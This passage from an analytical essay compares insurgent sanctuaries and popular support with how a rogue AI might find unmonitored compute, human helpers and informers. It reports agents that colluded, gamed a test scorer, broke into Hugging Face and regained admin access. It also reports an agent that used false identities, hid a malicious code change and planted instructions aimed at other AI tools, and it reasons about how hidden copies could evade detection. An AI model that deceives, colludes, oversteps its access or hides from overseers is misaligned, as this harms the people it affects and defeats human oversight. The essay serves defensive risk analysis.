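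The order of events suggests that preparation and the loss of sponsors mattered at different stages. Aleppo fell in the first three days, when the rebels still had to beat units that were trying to hold their ground. One of these was the 25th Division, possibly the best in the army, but Assad did not bring al-Hasan back to command it until 2 December. HTS's training and drones probably mattered most in those first three days. In the south, however, former rebels who had not trained in Idlib turned on Assad in December and took the region within days. Russia had kept them armed after 2018. Their revolt shows that little held the government together once its army had started to lose.

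Turkey's role is harder to judge. SWP says that the offensive needed Turkey's approval, but also that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan later seemed uneasy about how fast the rebels advanced. Turkey protected the enclave but did not plan the outcome. It probably wanted a limited attack that would force Assad to negotiate.

Few people saw the collapse coming. *'This ain't gonna work'* (Partrick) describes how Assad attended a summit of Muslim leaders in Saudi Arabia in early November 2024, after which Erdoğan said he hoped to meet Assad. *How Syria's Dynasty Collapsed* (Dahi, 2025) also describes a government that seemed to have survived the war and was emerging from isolation. The government was already corrupt and its soldiers were already unpaid, but these problems did not look decisive until the army had to fight.

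### What the cases share

| War | Refuge | Local help | Government's main foreign backers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Yugoslavia (until July 1949) and Albania | Considerable, some of it coerced | United States, still helping | Insurgents lost |
| Cuba | Mountains inside the country | Peasants and an urban network | United States, had stopped sending arms | Insurgents won |
| Bolivia | Remote hills inside the country | Almost none | United States, still helping | Insurgents lost |
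| Afghanistan | Pakistan | Strong among Pashtuns, the largest ethnic group | United States, had withdrawn its troops | Insurgents won |
| Syria | Idlib, under Turkish protection | An enclave that HTS governed | Russia and Iran, had cut their help | Insurgents won |

All three winners had a refuge that the government could not clear, and people around them who helped or at least kept quiet. They survived there until the government weakened. None of them had to destroy the government's army, because much of it stopped fighting.

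The three governments that fell had also lost much of their foreign help, while the two that survived had not. But with three of five governments falling, an exact match would occur by chance one time in ten, even if we had picked the wars at random. Backers also tend to leave governments that are already failing, which probably explains part of the American decisions in Cuba and Afghanistan. Syria is better evidence that losing foreign help contributes to a government's fall, because Israel's attacks on Assad's backers, Iran and Hezbollah, had little to do with how well he was governing.

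An earlier Afghan war suggests that it matters which kind of help a government loses. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops in February 1989, but it kept sending money and weapons, and the government in Kabul survived for three more years. It fell in April 1992, a few months after the aid ended.

The biggest weakness of these histories is that people write them about dramatic wars. Three of the five insurgencies here won, whereas insurgents won 16% of the endings in *It Takes Two*, which itself leaves out most early failures. Many bands must have hidden in mountains, waiting for the government to weaken, until someone reported them. Governments have also survived losing a foreign backer, but fewer historians have a reason to write about them. Guevara made the same mistake when he planned his campaign in Bolivia by generalising from the one Latin American *foco* that had worked.

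## Unmonitored compute as a rogue AI's sanctuary

The Taliban had Pakistan and HTS had Idlib. A rogue AI would need compute that nobody willing and able to stop it is watching. The types of sanctuary that researchers use for insurgents carry over roughly as follows:

- Voluntary sanctuary is compute whose owner knows about the AI and lets it stay. The owner might be a state that wants to use the AI against a rival, or a cloud company that wants its money.
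- Involuntary sanctuary is compute whose owner doesn't know the AI is there.
- Internal sanctuary is compute inside the developer's own systems, which the AI uses for purposes the developer never approved.

The analogy is weakest for involuntary sanctuary. A weak state often knows guerrillas are camped in its border province but lacks the soldiers to remove them, whereas someone who finds a rogue AI on their server can usually switch the server off. An AI's involuntary sanctuary therefore depends on the owner not knowing it is there. The exception is an owner who knows something is wrong but can't tell which customer is responsible, and so would have to cut off all of them.

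Rented compute falls between the first two types. A cloud company that rents processors to an AI that uses a false name has agreed to the rental without knowing who the customer is. If the company later finds out and keeps taking the money, the sanctuary becomes voluntary.

### Would a willing host matter as much?

Only six of RAND's decided wars involved an unwilling host, too few to show that a willing one helps insurgents more, though RAND suspected that a friendly government helped them more than the safe ground did. The case for applying this contrast to a rogue AI therefore has to rest on what a willing host could add, such as electricity, replacement chips and protection from foreign courts. An owner who doesn't know about the AI gives it none of these, and the AI can use only as much compute as it can take without the owner noticing.

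However, a willing host can betray the AI it shelters, as Carter suspected states of doing to terrorist groups they sheltered. The host knows which machines to unplug. Unlike a state sheltering guerrillas, it can also copy the AI's weights, retrain the copy to obey, and shut down the original. A state that wants an AI's abilities therefore has little reason to keep sheltering one it doesn't control.

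A state might still want an AI that nobody can trace back to it. In Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a fictional scenario that branches off from another group's *AI 2027*, states release AIs for cyberwarfare partly because the AIs' origin is hard to establish. Other countries tolerate rogue AIs for their cheap labour. These motives are guesses, but they resemble those of real sponsors, who often arm rebels to exhaust a rival and don't much care whether the rebels win.

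The timeline also describes a plausible way for a company to become a host. A cloud provider notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run unusually large workloads, and realises that the customer is probably a powerful AI. It expects that if it tells the authorities, they will confiscate the AI and pay nothing. The company or one of its employees instead copies the weights and sells access to them. This betrayal is worse than the kind Carter describes, because it spreads the AI instead of ending it. The scenario also suggests that companies might report more often if governments compensated them for the business they lose by doing so.

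### How large could a hidden population become?

In Ånestrand's timeline, written in May 2025, rogue AIs first spread in mid-2026, after a company openly releases the weights of a capable model. There are about 100,000 running copies by November 2026, a million by April 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year. The number of copies doubles every six or seven weeks from November to April, then grows more slowly. About 70% of the copies in November 2026 exist to earn money, mostly for the people who launched them, while 20% work on cyberwarfare and 3% pursue destructive goals.

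These numbers come from one person's forecast and shouldn't be treated as evidence. If each copy needs eight processors, and each processor rents for $2 an hour (both numbers are invented), a copy costs $384 a day, and 100,000 copies would occupy 800,000 processors and cost about $14 billion a year. A model small enough to run on one processor would cost an eighth as much, but it would probably be less capable. A rogue AI must therefore choose between strength and concealment, as insurgents do. In the timeline, the provider notices the AI because it is so large.

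Whether such a population grows depends on its earnings and on how quickly people find its copies. Suppose that each copy earns *e* a day and costs *c* a day to run, that setting up a new copy costs *k*, and that defenders shut down a share *d* of the copies each day. If the copies spend all their profit on new copies, their number *N* changes at the rate

dN/dt = N × [(e − c)/k − d]

With *e* = $400, *c* = $384 and *k* = $800, profit adds 2% to the population each day. If defenders find 1% of the copies a day, the population doubles in about 70 days. If they find 3%, it halves in about 70 days. As in the earlier guerrilla equation, the starting size doesn't affect whether the population grows.

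In the equation, higher rent can also stop growth without anyone finding the copies. If rent rises by 5%, each copy costs more than it earns, and the population shrinks even when *d* is zero. The AI could avoid rent by hijacking machines, but their owners would have a reason to investigate the unpaid use, so *d* would probably rise.

Most of the rebel groups Lewis found in Uganda did not last, but the groups that come to mind are the ones that did. This selection bias weakens the argument, made by some people who worry about rogue AIs, that such AIs would be very hard to eliminate once they had split into a few hundred separate cells, because insurgencies and hacker networks have proved so hard to eliminate. A group can also be hard to eliminate without being able to win, as Colombia's FARC was for decades. Unlike a mountain refuge, processors wear out and become outdated, so a hidden AI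 that can't get new chips would fall further behind the AIs working for its opponents.

### When the refuge supplies the recruits

The biggest difference between a guerrilla camp and a data centre is that a data centre provides fighters as well as shelter. Yugoslavia protected Greek guerrillas, but it could not turn an empty barracks into a trained battalion. A rogue AI that gains enough processors can run another copy of itself, and the copy already knows everything the original knows. Sanctuary and recruitment, which are separate needs for guerrillas, are therefore nearly the same for an AI.

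Closing a sanctuary should therefore do more immediate damage to an AI than to an insurgency. When Tito closed his border, the guerrillas in the Greek mountains were still alive and armed, and the Greek army needed another offensive to beat them. A copy of an AI stops working when someone switches off its processors. If defenders shut down half of the AI's compute, they halve the number of copies it can run as well as the places it can hide.

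But the defeat may not last, because storing the weights takes far less equipment than running them. Defeated guerrillas still have to eat and talk to their neighbours, while a stored copy can sit unused until someone runs it again. Defenders could shut down every running copy and still not know whether a stored one remained.

Identical copies also share the same weaknesses. In the earlier illustration, ten guerrillas were unlikely to die out because each faced separate risks. Suppose instead that investigators have a 30% chance of finding a sign that gives away every copy of an AI. The chance of losing all the running copies is then at least 30%, whether there are ten or ten thousand. Defenders who captured one copy could also test how the others are likely to behave, and would learn much more than they could from interrogating a captured guerrilla.

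### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a model that OpenAI had given a task and software tools. The task was ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability. It had also meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from each other.

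The best account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the test's automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

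Recruitment was easy. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. Some also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Guevara, by contrast, recruited no local peasants in Bolivia. The agents had far more in common than Guevara and the peasants did, since most ran on the same few models and wanted to pass the same test.

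METR judged that the agents together reached several goals that one agent probably could not have reached alone. But they also duplicated work, got into conflicts, and never found a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on the check they were trying to get past.

METR did not examine how OpenAI detected and contained the agents, so the following dates come mostly from OpenAI's own technical report.

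| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the test | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared internal service | Took the service offline, then resumed testing on 7 July |
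| 13 July | Hugging Face was under attack | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to other suspicious activity | OpenAI began investigating |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in | Stopped the test and began containment |

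The agents had reached the internet by 8 July, and OpenAI took 12 days to begin containing them. Containment began about eight weeks after the first sighting in May. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible, but it found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

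The attack was over before containment began. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. If the agents could have carried on indefinitely, OpenAI's 12 days would have mattered much more. In under 13 hours they had gone from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

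### Was it a foothold?

OpenAI's processors were an internal sanctuary for these agents despite the company's many monitoring tools. On 27 June, staff saw part of what was happening and could have stopped it, but decided not to, probably because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce alarming activity. Compute can therefore be effectively unmonitored even when someone is collecting the alerts.

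The sanctuary depended on OpenAI, however. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the intrusion suggests that the model ever ran on anyone else's processors. The agents could send commands to Hugging Face's servers, but their reasoning took place on OpenAI's machines, in test runs that OpenAI had started and could end. The agents stopped when those runs ended. They had no income, and they were trying to pass a test, which gave them little reason to look for a permanent place to run. Insurgents in this position would depend on the army for food and shelter, and would have them only for a short time.

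On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. The model mainly responsible for the July attack had also gone through some of its training while earlier agents had a message board and internet access, and it may have learned to look for both, without OpenAI meaning to teach it this. Guerrillas similarly leave behind hidden weapons and experienced fighters.

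OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Similar behaviour could arise elsewhere, because companies reward models for solving problems aggressively. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives this as a reason why a model might take extra compute inside an AI company without permission. The developer would have to find such a model even if it had no wish to overthrow anyone.

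In Ånestrand's timeline, rogue AIs begin with an openly released model that people deliberately set loose. The agents of July 2026 instead ran on models that OpenAI controlled, one of which it had never intended to release. They were much easier to shut down because one company owned both the weights and the processors. If the same behaviour had appeared in a model that anyone could download, no company could have recalled it.

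### Who did it?

For four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. It made the connection when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Two hostile governments might have taken much longer to make the connection, or never made it, because they would have been less willing to share evidence than the two companies were.

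RAND has studied what might happen while a government doesn't know who attacked it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, called "Robot Insurgency", that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had since spread through computer systems around the world.

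In the first half, participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the AI could spread. They thought the United States could not do both, since it is hard to mobilise against a country while asking it to cooperate closely. Participants in all four exercises suggested setting up a back channel with China in advance.

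A wrong guess could therefore give a rogue AI a sanctuary. If the United States blamed China and prepared for war, each government would have reasons to keep the other's investigators away from its data centres, and an AI in either country would be safer. Salehyan found that rebels have benefited similarly from hostility between neighbouring states.

Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better defences for infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But they recognised that the government had a limited view of private networks and would need information from the owners, like an army in a district where only the villagers know who the guerrillas are.

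The exercises are weak evidence about how a real crisis would go. Nobody played China, so they could not show whether it would cooperate. RAND's table of participants lists 17 current or former US officials among the 50, and 11 of those were in the same exercise. The scenario also starts after the stage at which most rebellions fail. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but in the scenario the AI had already spread around the world. A government facing a few hundred copies at three cloud companies would have many more options.

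### Pulling every plug

If defenders can't tell which machines a rogue AI is using, they may consider attacking all of them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways to counter an AI that has spread worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would act against the rogue AI. Vermeer chose measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone.

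The first option, exploding a nuclear weapon high above the ground, would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a large area, including those of hospitals and power stations. It could destroy some of the AI's processors, but the effect on any one data centre would depend on its location and how well its owner had protected it. The second option, an internet shutdown, would leave the processors running. It would cut copies of the AI off from each other, from their money and from people they had deceived, but a copy in a data centre with its own power supply could keep working until the connection returned.

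Both options resemble an army firing into a village because guerrillas might be in it. In Kress and Szechtman's model, such fire creates recruits for the insurgency. Neither option would do that, because a ruined hospital computer doesn't become a copy of the AI. But the damage would fall on the companies and officials whose help defenders would need to find the remaining copies. Specialised AI tools could be much more selective if they could identify the right machines, but defenders would then have to trust a second set of powerful AIs with wide access to computer systems.

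### Tracking the chips

Governments would be less tempted by blunt measures if they already knew where the advanced chips were. One idea for locating a chip is to have a trusted server send it a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the message travels both ways. Replies to several servers would narrow down the location.

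Suppose a country has bought 10,000 chips and 9,500 of them respond from where they should be. Investigators then have 500 chips to look for. If a copy of the AI needs eight chips, those 500 could run at most 62 copies. This is much more useful than knowing only that a rogue AI might be somewhere in the country. Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a broken connection, and the method doesn't cover older chips that can't respond.

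A location check doesn't show what a chip is running, so a hijacked processor in an ordinary data centre would pass. Ånestrand's timeline therefore also includes strict identity checks on cloud customers and monitoring of how people use compute. Cloud companies in the timeline resist the identity checks because they are making money from rogue AIs, and many of the AIs get past the checks by hacking or with human help. The table shows where each measure could help.

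| Where the AI runs | Locating chips | Checking customers' identities | Monitoring what chips run |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a willing state | Could reveal undeclared data centres | Little use if the state controls the cloud company | Needs the state's cooperation |
| On compute rented under a false name | Little use | Useful | Useful |
| On hijacked machines | Little use | Little use | Useful |
| Inside the developer's systems | Little use | Little use | Useful |

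Monitoring what chips run appears in every row, but it is the most intrusive of the three. Cloud customers have good reasons to keep their work private. Uganda's village informers worked for a very repressive state, and a government that could inspect every large computation could use that power against its critics.

A developer can monitor its own processors without raising most of these problems, because it owns the machines and chose what to run on them. Internal sanctuary should therefore be the easiest kind to close. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would add tighter network controls, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and a centralised process for responding to incidents. The centralised process may matter most, because in June OpenAI's staff had already traced an alert to the right test and let the test continue.

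## Human allies of a rogue AI, and people who would report it

A rogue AI with enough processors can recruit by running more copies of itself, so it would not need people as fighters. It would still need some of the other things a population gives insurgents, including labour, cover and silence. Popular support for a rogue AI would be public sympathy, while tangible support would be the accounts, work, money and protection that people provide. RAND found that when insurgents had one kind of support without the other, tangible support usually decided who won. A rogue AI that almost everyone hated could therefore still be dangerous if it could get what it needed through payment or deception.

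### What would it need people for?

| Need | What a person could do | What could reduce the need |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Open a bank account, sign a lease, register a company | Stolen identities, cryptocurrency |
| Physical work | Install and repair processors, move goods | Robots |
| Access | Share a password, open a door, approve a piece of code | Better hacking |
| Protection | Hide a machine, mislead investigators, campaign against a shutdown | Little, as long as people run the police, the courts and the power supply |

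A shop in San Francisco shows how far AI agents' need for human help has already shrunk. Andon Labs, which sets up businesses for AI agents to run, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. But people at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits (SFist, 2026), and the company is the legal employer of the two shop workers (Fortune, 2026). When Luna recommended dismissing a worker, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

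Luna did most of a manager's work but still needed someone else's legal identity. A rogue AI would need one too, though a single person willing to register a company might be enough.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could replace human followers. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems that outperformed the best human experts and could control robots would let a leader replace them. The leader would not need to automate the whole army, because some coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

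Forethought focuses mainly on human plotters, such as heads of state, generals and the leaders of AI companies. They already have the authority to put AI systems into an army or a ministry, which a rogue AI lacks. The argument therefore explains why an AI that controlled a robot army would need few people, but not how it would get the army.

Forethought mentions that a plotter might stage a coup with AI systems he wrongly believed were loyal to him, and that those systems might later take power themselves. He would be a far more valuable ally than anyone the AI could hire online. However, Forethought thinks people are less likely to use an AI that is obviously misaligned, so an AI already known to be rogue would have trouble finding such a plotter.

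### Paid allies

The best record of AI agents hiring people comes from RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 for that purpose. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) analysed 303 job listings from the site's first weeks and found that 99 (33%) had arrived through channels meant for software. The median pay was $25 per worker. One job was to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Other listings offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency for registering with financial platforms that check identity documents. If a rogue AI could buy verified accounts at that price, it could meet its need for a legal identity cheaply.

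A person can also post through a software channel, so the 99 listings were not necessarily posted by AI agents acting alone. Workers could not tell whether a poster was an AI agent either, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used software channels.

Within a week, people looking for jobs had overrun the board where AI agents were supposed to post tasks, according to Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going*. Very few of them got work. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures, but by either, employers had filled less than 3% of the places on offer.

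*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the market again at the end of May and found 779 genuine job listings. Almost half (48.5%) asked for some physical action, and 31% asked workers to prove their identity. Only 72 listings had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 display names. Two rival websites were nearly empty. The figures show what employers asked for but not what workers did, and more than half of the listings had already been cancelled.

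*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI agent could commit physical crimes through people it hires on such sites. The listings make this plausible for crimes that can be divided into innocent-looking errands. They are weaker evidence that people would knowingly take serious risks for an AI. A worker motivated by money might also report the AI for a reward, unless he fears prosecution himself.

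The price of paid help also depends on what people could earn elsewhere. In Colombia, guerrilla attacks rose in coffee-growing areas when wages there fell. If AI put many people out of work, a rogue AI might be able to hire helpers more cheaply.

### Deceived allies

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had tried to deceive real people. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

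In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several false identities it had created to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to other people. A member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in a secure environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

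Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so the incident shows that a model may try to trick people into giving it access because this helps with its task. The incident is weak evidence about how often such attempts would succeed. AISI says that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on people being vigilant.

The agent was trying to finish a test, not to survive as a rogue AI, and AISI can't say how far it understood that the people were real. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the agent think it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but it behaved the same way in some runs without the error. By contrast, METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

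An agent that fails to deceive one maintainer can easily try a hundred others. But each failure leaves another person who has seen the code, and people who discover that they were tricked have a reason to report it.

### Persuaded allies

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, usually about a British political issue, and rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. It also did better than ordinary people and the winners of a persuasion tournament.

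In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A rogue AI that needed someone to keep a secret for a year would probably have to keep persuading them.

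The AI's advantage also depended on writing a lot very quickly. Its messages averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, participants rated it as more human, but it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A rogue AI posing as a person has to write like one, so it might have to choose between persuading people and avoiding notice.

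Giving a few pence to a children's charity is also very different from hiding a server from the police. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and they were asked to do something legal and kind. The experiments are better evidence that an AI could win sympathy, for example for a campaign against a shutdown, than that it could persuade people to commit crimes.

### Committed allies

A committed ally helps because he cares about the AI or believes in its cause. He would be the most useful kind of ally because the AI would not have to pay or deceive him, and he might keep quiet even when doing so harmed him. The evidence that such people exist is mostly anecdotal. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He told the press and arranged for a lawyer to talk to it, and Google fired him. In August 2025 OpenAI removed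 GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but soon restored it for paying customers after users protested, some of whom described it as a friend.

None of these people helped an AI escape anyone's control. Lemoine's case also shows that a committed ally can be a poor conspirator, because someone who thinks an AI is being wronged may want to tell everyone.

Surveys of how attached people feel to chatbots would measure something like popular support, but most sympathisers never act. Even so, a tiny share who did could be enough. If ten million people felt strongly attached to an AI and one in 100,000 of them would break the law for it (both numbers are invented), the AI would have 100 committed helpers.

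### Who would notice?

Cloud companies, banks, people who deal with a rogue AI online, and other AI systems could protect it by staying silent, as villagers protect new rebels. Most people would presumably prefer not to be ruled by a rogue AI, so in the information model of Berman and colleagues, nearly everyone who knew about one would have a reason to report it.

Few of the people who would report a rogue AI would know they were dealing with one, and failure to recognize it may prevent more reports than unwillingness to inform. Ugandan villagers can see that strangers have moved into the forest, but a bank whose customer is a hidden AI sees a name and an ordinary pattern of payments.

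Suppose that each person who deals with the AI in a given month has a 1% chance of realising what it is and reporting it. If it deals with 200 people, the chance of at least one report that month is 87%. If it deals with only 20, the chance falls to 18%. An AI that needs less from people is therefore less likely to be reported. This calculation assumes that each person's chance of reporting is independent of the others', but a news story describing the warning signs would raise everyone's chance of recognising the AI at once.

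People who recognise something suspicious may also not report it. In the AISI incident, two outsiders treated the code as suspect and protected themselves, but they had no particular reason to think that an AI in a government test was behind it. By AISI's account, the investigation began when its own security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of that alert, three days after the first unsanctioned action, and later notified GitHub, the website that hosted the project.

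Institutions may be better informers than individuals. Banks in many countries already have to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. Cloud companies can see which customers run unusually large workloads. Job sites could screen listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 51 abusive listings on RentAHuman with one false alarm. They developed the rules after classifying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new listings, especially if an AI knew the rules.

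### Could the defenders lose people's help?

In Iraq, civilians gave fewer tips after government forces accidentally killed civilians. Defenders who shut down a cloud provider or part of the internet to stop a rogue AI could harm many bystanders, for example by delaying hospital treatment or leaving people unable to pay their rent. Few of these bystanders would be likely to join the AI, but some might stop cooperating with the defenders.

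Companies could have the most to lose from reporting. Suppose a cloud provider thinks there is a 10% chance that a customer is a rogue AI, and expects investigators to close its data centre for a week at a cost of $2 million. Reporting is worth it only if the company values catching a real rogue AI at more than $20 million. If investigators isolated only that customer's machines, at a cost of $50,000, the threshold would fall to $500,000. Companies would therefore report weaker suspicions if shutdowns were more precise or if they were compensated for their losses.

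People might instead blame the AI for the disruption, as Lyall thinks Chechen villagers blamed insurgents for attracting Russian shells. Which side they blamed could depend on whether they believed a rogue AI existed. Guerrillas leave bodies and burned police stations, but an AI that was hiding successfully might leave no evidence the public could see. If a government closed data centres to remove it, people would be asked to accept real losses with only the government's word that there was a threat. It would be much easier to persuade them if the AI had already caused visible harm.

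### Would copies inform on each other?

Rebels often change sides because they are tired, frightened or offered an amnesty. HTS set up a centre to encourage Assad's soldiers to defect, and Uganda's amnesty let surviving rebels come home. Copies of an AI don't get hungry or miss their families, and they may share a goal so completely that no copy gains by betraying the rest.

The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence so far. Agents joined the attack readily, which suggests strong solidarity. METR's investigators found that agents recruited "sacrificial" volunteers, who deliberately ended their own runs to help the others. One agent did much of the organising. Of 30 agent runs METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments traceable to it.

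The agents that didn't quickly join the attack were the most likely to report it, but none of the warnings in OpenAI's published timeline came from an agent. They came from OpenAI's staff, monitoring tools, an outage and Hugging Face. This doesn't show that copies never inform. Helping the others gave many of these agents their best chance of a good score, and an agent may have lost very little, by its own standards, by ending a run early. Copies with competing tasks, or copies trained to report misconduct, might behave differently.

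Different models might be more likely to report each other, since they have less in common. But in the July attack, a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The first agent also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding tools into running malicious code. An AI system that defenders rely on to report a rogue AI could therefore be tricked into helping it.

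Similarity between copies could also help the defenders. When one guerrilla accepts an amnesty, his comrades may still refuse, because each has his own reasons for fighting. If a captured copy of an AI accepted an offer and revealed where the others were, the same offer might work on many of them. The defenders would have to check what it told them, since a copy still loyal to the others could pretend to accept.

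### Universal hostility, or a few helpers?

One argument that a rogue AI would be isolated is that it would have no natural constituency. Most insurgencies can appeal to a class, an ethnic group or a region that expects to gain from victory, but an AI that threatened everyone would have trouble doing the same. It would resemble Guevara in Bolivia, where he was a stranger and the local people informed on him. Its human helpers would also know that it might discard them once it could replace them, as Forethought expects a successful coup leader to do with his supporters.

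Others think that hostility would matter little because so few helpers are needed. For example, according to the US Department of Justice, one Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, helped North Korean IT workers pose as Americans and get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme earned more than $17 million between 2020 and 2023. Almost no one at those companies would knowingly have helped North Korea, but their hostility didn't protect them because they didn't know whom they had hired.

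The North Korean workers had a government behind them, and investigators eventually found Chapman, so her case doesn't show that such a scheme can last. Both views could also be correct, because a rogue AI could have almost no popular support and still get enough tangible support to keep running. Whether it could do more than survive would depend on how many people it needed, how long they kept quiet, and how many copies of it each person could serve.

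Researchers could measure some of this by hiring people for harmless work, giving them increasingly clear signs that their employer was an unsupervised AI, and counting how many carried on, quit or told someone. If nearly everyone reported it within days, a rogue AI would struggle to keep even a few knowing helpers. If most carried on, there would be much less reason to rely on public hostility. Researchers could also record how many people an AI agent needs to run a small business for a year, and whether that number falls as models improve.

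Court records from fraud and sanctions cases could show how long helpers operate before they are caught and who reports them. But the records would overstate the risk of exposure, because they leave out helpers who were never caught.
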